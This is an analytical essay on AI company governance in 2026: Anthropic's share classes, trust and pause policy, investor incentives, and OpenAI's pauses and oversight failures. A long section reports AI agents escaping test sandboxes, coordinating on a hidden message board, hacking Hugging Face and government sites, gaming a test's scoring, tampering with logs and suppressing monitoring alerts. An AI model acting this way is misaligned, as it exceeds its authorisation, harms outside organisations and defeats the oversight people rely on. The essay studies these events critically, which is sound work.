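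Anthropic could still afford a short delay. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, enough for at least two years of the average payments under the lower total. Its customers would also keep paying for existing models while a new one was on hold. The commitments are therefore a poor excuse for refusing to delay a release by three months. They are a much more serious obstacle to stopping for several years, which might be necessary if researchers found a basic problem they didn't know how to fix.

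OpenAI is in a similar position. In October 2025 it agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and the following month Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. If OpenAI stopped building new models, Microsoft could lose both as a shareholder and as a supplier. According to Directions on Microsoft, Amazon also planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a cloud deal. An investor that also sells computing power to a company has an unusually strong reason to want the company to keep using more of it.

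### Does capital reward speed or safety?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors mostly reward speed. A company can't recover what it has already spent on data centres, and investors have valued its remaining plans on the assumption that it will keep moving fast. They conclude that this money "will not let the companies slow down either". That is probably too strong, given how much cash Anthropic has, and they don't measure how investors have reacted to actual delays. But Anthropic's statements to investors support their general point. In thezvi's reading, the prospectus says that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The prospectus also makes clear that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

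The opposing view is that a company's owners should want to prevent disasters, because a company that causes one may face lawsuits, lose customers or have to withdraw its products. That incentive isn't always enough. Boeing's shareholders lost many billions of dollars after the 737 MAX crashes and would have been much better off if the company had fixed the software beforehand. But they didn't know about the fault, and the people who could have told them had reasons to keep quiet.

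This argument is stronger for diversified owners, such as pension funds and index funds, which hold shares in thousands of companies. Scholars of corporate governance call them universal owners. An ordinary shareholder in an AI company can lose only the money invested in that company, however much damage it does to others. A universal owner also holds shares in many of the other companies that could be harmed, so it bears much more of the damage.

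Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and all other companies together are worth $60 trillion. Releasing a model now would make the AI company 10% more valuable, but might cause a disaster that wiped it out and halved the value of the others. A founder whose whole fortune is in the AI company would gain 10% if things went well and lose everything in a disaster, so the founder would profit on average from the release if the chance of disaster were below about 9%. A fund that owns 1% of every company would gain $1 billion if things went well but lose about $310 billion in a disaster, so it should oppose the release if the chance of disaster is above about 0.3%.

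The fund also has less reason to want a race. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut their precautions because each would much rather win than see a rival succeed. A fund that owns both teams doesn't care which one wins, so it would prefer both to take full precautions. If universal owners controlled every leading AI company, they might secure the restraint that the companies can't manage separately.

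But the funds don't control these companies. They can't outvote the founders at Meta or Alphabet, and many shares in other AI companies have no vote or aren't on sale to the public. The person who votes a fund's shares also usually isn't the one whose savings are at risk. Fund managers typically earn a small percentage of the money they manage, and clients compare them with other managers. A manager who spends millions investigating AI risk bears the whole cost, while rival funds get most of the benefit.

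The owners would also need a good estimate of the risk. In the example, a fund that thinks the chance of disaster is one in a million should want the release as much as the founder does. Most of the information the fund could use to estimate that chance comes from the company. Thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down the danger considerably in its prospectus, mentioning existential risk only briefly.

The financial argument also fails for the worst disasters. Thezvi points out that Anthropic might kill everyone, "but in that case the stock and the bond perform identically". No investment would pay out after human extinction, so investors can't profit from predicting it correctly, and market prices are unlikely to give much warning of it.

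## Anthropic's trust and founder share after its stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The seven founders who control most of the votes had all previously worked at OpenAI. Like OpenAI's founders, they wanted to keep investors from deciding questions of safety. OpenAI had relied on one small board to do this, but Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board.

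### Five classes of share

Investors can find the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and thezvi both list the five classes of share it describes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Does it earn money? |
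|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| F | A company whose members are the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of special issues | No |
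| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Only Class A shares were for sale. "General matters" include shareholder proposals and the election of any director the trust doesn't choose. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that Anthropic told buyers they can't change the result of these votes "regardless of how they vote".

The founders decide by majority how to cast their Class F vote, so any four of them control it. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder's ordinary shares carry another 1.6% of the total vote, so the seven have about 61% when they all agree. The Class F vote stays at 50.1% of the total even when Anthropic issues new shares. The founders could also sell all their ordinary shares and still win every general vote, whereas Mark Zuckerberg would lose votes at Meta if he sold enough of his stock.

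*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the design with that of the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors. Unlike the family, which owns a valuable stake in the newspaper, Anthropic's trustees own no stake in Anthropic. The company says no other public company has a structure quite like its own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

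### What the trust can do

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, and at first the trust chose only one of the company's five directors. It is supposed to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who made his career in global health.

The trustees' power lies in choosing directors, who can dismiss the chief executive if enough of them agree. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said that the trust itself "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. That is still true under the prospectus, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Judged by the four conditions for a gatekeeper, the trustees have considerable independence but only indirect authority.

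The trust's authority depends on how many board seats it controls. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the board members six weeks before the listing. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Outside investors with a special class of share had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the trust, which had filled three of them with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth was vacant.

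Accounts of the board since the listing differ slightly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, counts four directors whom the trust appoints and removes, and three whom the founders control through their 50.1%. On that count, outside investors no longer have a seat of their own to fill. Thezvi agrees that the trust's directors form a majority but calls one of their seats "trickier". Anthropic says the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove these directors, which leaves room for an exception. The trust's directors can win any vote if all four of their seats are dependable, but they need another director's vote if only three are.

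### Who can overrule the trustees

The trust has never been entirely secure. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an original design in which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. This power was meant to protect shareholders if the trustees behaved badly, and the required majority was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. Fortune (2026) called the power a "kill switch" in June, before the listing.

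By October, loops could find nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its publicly filed founding document, that allowed the trust to be dissolved without its consent. The certificate did allow the company to turn the trust's share into an ordinary one, but only if the trust consented. loops concluded that any way of dissolving the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public.

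After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. If so, the people best placed to overrule the trustees are now those who build the models, whereas in the 2023 design they were the shareholders. This fits the aim of keeping investors out of safety decisions, but it also gives the trust less power over the people it might most need to restrain. The extent of that loss depends on how large a majority of employees the founders need.

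Employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Someone who has given away a fortune may care less about profit than a typical shareholder. But these employees still have a reason to want a higher share price, because it means more money for the charities.

The power to overrule the trust could also change how a crisis like OpenAI's would play out at Anthropic. In TIME's 2024 article *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, recalled telling worried investors and clients that what happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening there too. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat their board. Anthropic's employees could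 make the same threat, and may also be able to vote.

### A disputed release

Suppose Anthropic is a week away from releasing a new model. The trustees think the model is too dangerous to release, but all seven founders want to go ahead.

The trustees can't order a halt, so they would have to persuade the directors they elected. Those directors owe their legal duties to the company and its public purpose, and they may disagree with the people who chose them. If all four vote for a halt, they beat the other three and the board can instruct Dario Amodei to hold the model back. If he refuses, the same four votes are enough to dismiss him. Other outcomes are possible:

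| Situation | Votes to halt | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four trust directors want a halt | 4 | 3 | The board halts the release |
| One trust director sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead unless the trust replaces that director in time |
| One trust seat is vacant | 3 | 3 | Amodei breaks the tie, and the release goes ahead |

The last row uses a rule from before the listing that lets the chief executive decide tied votes. If that rule still applies, a single vacant seat is enough for the trust to lose its majority, and one was vacant in October. The "trickier" seat matters in the second row because the trust might lose the vote 3–4, with no remedy, if it can't freely replace the director in that seat.

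The trust might need only a few days to remove one of its own directors, because it holds the only Class T share and needs nobody else's vote. Finding a qualified successor willing to join a board that is fighting its chief executive could take much longer.

The founders can't use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors. They could replace any of the other three directors who wavered, but they would still lose the board vote 4–3. They would then need the employees' help to overrule the trust. Organising that vote would probably take weeks, so the trust could probably keep the model on hold for that long even if it lost in the end.

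However, the founders run the company, know the release date, and can publish a model before the part-time directors can arrange a meeting to vote on it. It also isn't clear that a release decision would go to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on a release. A board can normally intervene without such a mandate, but only if someone tells the directors that there is a decision to make.

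Now suppose the founders want to hold the model back and the trustees want it released, perhaps because it would help hospitals and banks defend themselves against hackers. Amodei can withhold it without a vote. The trust's four directors could order him to release it and dismiss him if he refused, but they would then need a new chief executive and enough cooperative staff to launch a model that the founders had called unsafe. The founders could also ask the employees to help them overrule the trust, as before.

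The founders can stop a release much more easily than the trustees can. One founder, as chief executive, can do it by instructing his staff. The trustees would have to learn of the danger, convince four directors and get the board to meet before the model is released. Public shareholders can neither stop a release nor force one.

### When the founders leave

If the company that holds the founders' share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. When the transition ends, about a year and a half after the number of founders fell below three, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. Until then, a very small group could have control. If only three founders were left, two of them could cast 50.1% of the votes.

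Removing those two classes would strengthen the trust considerably, because it would still choose most of the board and the founders and employees would no longer have the shares needed to overrule it. Public shareholders would presumably fill the remaining seats.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Voters could then replace only about a third of the directors in an ordinary year. Companies once widely used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win at least two annual elections to gain a majority. Many large American companies have since dropped it because it also makes directors slower to respond to shareholders.

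All seven of Anthropic's founders have stayed for more than five years. Thezvi expects their share to last beyond the date when Anthropic anticipates the singularity, when AI begins to advance too fast for people to follow. If the most dangerous decisions come in the next few years, the founders will make them.

### Why Anthropic wanted this, and who might object

Anthropic justifies the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in a passage quoted by The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term, and that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. It adds that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders,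 and that investors would find it harder to force through a merger or remove directors. For someone who fears that shareholders will demand speed, these drawbacks for investors are the reason for having the structure.

The trust and founder share stop investors from voting out a cautious leader, but they don't release Anthropic from its enormous contracts for computing power. They also don't make the leaders cautious. The leaders have told investors that they won't slow down on their own, although no shareholder could outvote them if they did.

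The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* gives the offer price as $83 a share. At that price, each founder received about $280 million for the shares they sold in the offering and kept a holding worth nearly $20 billion. If a long delay cut the share price by 10%, each would lose about $2 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce the personal loss to about $400 million. The pledge substantially weakens the charge that they are in it for the money, but it doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Founders who believe the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead also have a non-financial reason to release a risky model.

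The trustees have no such stake, but the directors they elect can have one. Financial Express reports that Hastings holds 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund that he set up, whose money he can't spend on himself, has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. These sums are small compared with the founders' stakes.

Frazier is concerned that the founders helped select the first trustees. This might preserve the company's mission, but it might also mean that the trustees are too close to the people they oversee. He calls the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Because the trustees elect their own successors, an early bias could last a long time.

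Expertise may be a bigger problem than loyalty. Anthropic wants trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, was an early trustee. But thezvi thinks the trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Narasimhan and Liddell, the directors on the board's safety and risk committee, have experience running large organisations but have not worked as AI researchers. They might be better at noticing that a process has gone wrong than at spotting a flaw in a technical argument that a model is safe.

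The trustees and outside directors depend on the company's own staff for most of what they know about its models, as OpenAI's old board did. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that "Anthropic’s mission needs machinery" (Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*). One useful mechanism would be an outside evaluator with access to the models and a duty to report to the trustees without going through management.

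Anthropic has instead used an exemption that brings management closer to the board's work. Because one shareholder, the trust, elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require its nominating and governance committee to be independent. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on that committee, although such committees normally check on executives. She can't choose the directors that the trust elects. Anthropic declined to comment on its governance plan.

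The law offers little help if all these people fail. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose if they own at least 2% of the company or, once it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so a worried charity could afford to bring a case. It would probably lose, because courts accept the directors' balance if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a person of sound judgement could make. People who own no shares can't sue on this ground, even if a model has harmed them.

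Anthropic can point out that its directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions whoever held power, even if someone with no commitment to its mission obtained the trust's share. In 2023 the company also described the trust fairly modestly, as an experiment from which it expected to learn.

That experiment has not yet included a public fight with management on the scale of OpenAI's in 2023. The trustees may have changed decisions in private, by asking awkward questions or by choosing a director whom the founders would have passed over, but outsiders would probably not hear about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat an untested power to stop something as unproven, and by that standard nobody can yet rely on the trust to halt a release. The trust has also had little time to act. Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows it, dates its first board majority to April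 2026, seven months before the listing.

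## The 2026 security incidents: who noticed and who stopped the work

Neither Anthropic's trustees nor OpenAI's safety committee has publicly overruled a chief executive about a dangerous model. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff had to decide several times whether to stop AI agents that were breaking out of their tests. Their decisions are unusually well documented because the company published a technical report and let outside researchers examine part of the record.

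To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran them as agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. It switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Agents got out of the sandboxes, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Almost eight weeks from sighting to stop

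OpenAI's technical report and a companion post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Testing and training went on |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents misusing an internal service during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
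| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of that service | They took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing two days later |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led them to the Hugging Face breach | They stopped the hacking test |
| 25 July | Investigators had traced most of the activity to one research model | OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model |

The team that noticed the problem in May found that agents meant to work alone were leaving messages for one another on a message board, and that some had reached the internet. Both later made the breach possible. But the leaders who handled the July emergency didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that led to this.

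The best chance to prevent the breach probably came on 27 June, two weeks before it happened. Responders traced the suspicious activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using the internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They apparently didn't know that agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before. The on-call staff knew enough to stop the test but advised against doing so.

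OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. One possible reason is that the agents had been told to hack, so signs of hacking may have looked like signs that the test was working. Staff were also used to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. OpenAI had seen it for a decade and had fixed most of the cases it found, so another could easily have seemed routine. This would be an example of what Vaughan, writing about NASA, called the normalisation of deviance.

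On 4 July the agents used the internal service so heavily that it crashed. Staff treated this as a security problem and fixed it quickly, but they didn't ask why the agents kept trying to get out. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Many were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible, and the agents had gone looking for the answers elsewhere. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

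Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not discover that it was responsible for the break-in until 20 July, when its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI told the public that it was responsible on 21 July.

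By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI also took a while to shut down the model mainly responsible. It reported on 23 July that it had stopped every job using that family of models, but found another version still running on 29 July.

Some of the agents' written reasoning contained warning signs. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Nobody at OpenAI was reading this reasoning at the time, because the company's monitoring concentrated on agents that wrote code for its staff. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company improved that monitoring with this incident in mind, so the system might do less well against a different kind of attack.

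Of the four conditions for a gatekeeper, information failed most obviously, because what one team knew in May didn't reach the people who needed it in July. Authority may also have been unclear. OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights" over pausing or ending such work, which suggests that not everyone knew who could stop a test.

### What the outside investigators examined

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the agents came to work together. The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. They found a way to cheat on the whole test within four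 hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

The agents also tried to tamper with logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the agents falsified records of their own activity, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it found changed the logs its graders and monitors use. If that is right, investigators can rely on those logs, though OpenAI could only check the attempts it knew about.

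OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Redwood Research gives a slightly longer period, beginning on 26 June. Both periods start after the team saw the problem in May. The investigation was also about the agents' behaviour, not managers' decisions, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI to learn who knew what and who decided to continue.

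A commenter on the investigation's LessWrong page complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent review. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, though it acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months.

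### The August pause

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI halted all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. OpenAI announced a longer interruption on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

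The two reasons for this were the breach and early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The largest run resumed on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September.

The company said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model's activity adds roughly 20% to the computing power the activity uses. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued.

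OpenAI also changed what staff should do when they are unsure. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. To keep a test running, staff must now show that it is safe, as the US Navy's submarine builders must for every critical weld, whereas in June they could let a test continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. The rule still depends on people obeying it and on someone answering the alert, even in the middle of the night. OpenAI says it is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

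### The September pause and the restart

On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI noticed quickly. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that, according to the company, another AI model that monitors training detected the escape. But the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

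OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI says the pause began that day, but the public learned of it on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing another set of incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

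It resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, but did not announce this until 23 October. For those three weeks, outsiders had not been officially told that the pause was over.

OpenAI tested its defences by setting teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it restarted training. According to the company's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the tests revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That is only modest reassurance, since a capable agent might manage a harder route.

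The day before OpenAI announced the restart, METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs. OpenAI set the condition for restarting and also judged whether it had been met.

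### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

While training was paused, OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. News of the decision came on 28 September. Saachi Jain said this was because the model fell short on keeping to its tasks and being open with users.

This decision supports the optimists more than any other OpenAI made in 2026. The company tested a model, found a problem and withheld the model before it could harm customers. But the decision may also have served OpenAI's commercial interests, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides what it did. A better test would be whether the company withheld a model that customers loved but that posed a serious danger to everyone else.

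The delay to OpenAI's product line was also fairly short. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news that it was withholding GPT-6.1.

### Other companies, and the people who heard late

After reviewing about 141,000 of its own test runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. On 31 August it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it acted after its models had already reached other people's systems. Searching its old records was still useful, because a company that waits for victims to complain will miss intrusions that the victims never noticed.

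Google disclosed its own incident only after a newspaper asked about it. OpenAI also took months to reveal some of its earlier incidents. CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German website for programmers in the spring and used it as their own forum, and that this became known only in September. According to a lawsuit by the state of California, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists an intrusion into an Australian government site among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

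These delays matter partly because a victim who doesn't know about an intrusion can't change its passwords or check what is missing. They also make it harder for anyone outside the company to act as a gatekeeper. If regulators, investors and customers had known in May what one team at OpenAI knew, some of them might have asked why the tests were continuing.

### Costly restraint or a late reaction

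People who trust developers to stop can point out that OpenAI's most valuable work was interrupted twice within three months, neither time by order of a court or regulator. OpenAI says the summer pause carried out its commitment to slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe enough. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers in a single evening, but nobody is known to have overruled the people who called these pauses.

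Critics answer that OpenAI stopped training only after its agents had got out, and the dates support them. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios concludes from OpenAI's own report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Staff let the work continue when stopping would have meant losing only some test results, and stopped it when another company had been hacked and the public was about to find out.

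OpenAI did get much faster at stopping work. It took almost eight weeks to stop after the first sighting in May, but by its own account it paused on the day of the September escape. This is evidence that people can improve their control of AI after a failure, but it is weaker evidence about more capable models, which may be better at avoiding detection. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

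Learning from accidents also requires that people can recover from them. Hugging Face closed the breach, and OpenAI still had full control of the model's weights. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the outside investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last one. That may be too pessimistic, since another escape followed within ten weeks. But a company can't rely on its first serious loss of control being mild.

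The pauses were also short. OpenAI could stop part of its training for two weeks, or most of it for 11 days, without falling behind its competitors. If researchers found a problem that would take a year to solve, the same managers would have to give up far more, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows that they would.

### The situation in late November

By late November OpenAI had been training its frontier models without internet access for almost two months. It had also introduced Control Room, a central system that takes up to 35 seconds to stop an AI workload after a person or monitoring program decides to stop it. If Control Room fails, it blocks all the frontier research models until it is working again. Stopping by default is safer than relying on a kill switch that has to work in an emergency. But the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem, and in the summer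 that took weeks.

OpenAI also agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, access to its models, code and staff. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run. This should give outsiders much better information, but OpenAI has not said that they will be able to halt a run.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, claiming that it had endangered the public and misled people about its safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

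Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. He also wants the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and order OpenAI to change its practices, which could affect the company far more. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that their unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control, Exame reported on 24 November. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones, but neither had announced a general halt. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people could control them reliably.

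Keeping models in-house would protect customers, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risk, and that it had delayed a stage of pretraining to strengthen its security.

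## Anthropic's promise to pause, its delay of 2026, and proposals for an outside power to stop

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and each level required certain safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities outgrew its safeguards. In 2026, it chose to delay a stage of pretraining.

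### How the promise changed

At first the promise applied regardless of what other companies did, except in an extreme emergency. A footnote in the 2024 version weakened it: if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without proper safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government to act.

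Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause even if its competitors did not. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It would still consider delaying development, but only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The company's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If careful developers paused and careless ones didn't, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to study the most capable models. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a small lead can't take full precautions and still win, which supports part of this argument. But Anthropic's promise to pause depends on its having a significant lead, and that condition may almost never be met. Amodei says that American frontier companies are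 "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and a few months may not count as a significant lead.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a list of reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is, written by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. The list includes version 3.0. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework to comply with California's SB 53, and that it contained nothing binding about internal deployment. Version 3.0 is at least honest, since a company that expects to break a promise under pressure does better to withdraw it in advance. But employees and regulators could have held Anthropic to the old wording, and they can't do much with the new one.

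OpenAI has a similar escape clause. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change.

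OpenAI's clause is narrower than version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in one respect. OpenAI can use it only after a rival releases something dangerous, while Anthropic's policy only requires a rival to be close behind. But both companies have tied their caution to the behaviour of the least careful developer at the frontier. If that developer cuts its safeguards, OpenAI may cut its own to just above the same level, and nobody at either company has any say in how low that is.

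Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with the new policy. In it, the company warns that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't restrict themselves in the same way, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would let outside evaluators in unilaterally, but that any other slowing of frontier AI development had to be industry-wide.

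### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, five weeks after it filed the prospectus, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down unilaterally after all. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combined the announcement with a proposal for legislation. The company would begin pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act in line with human values and intentions), according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

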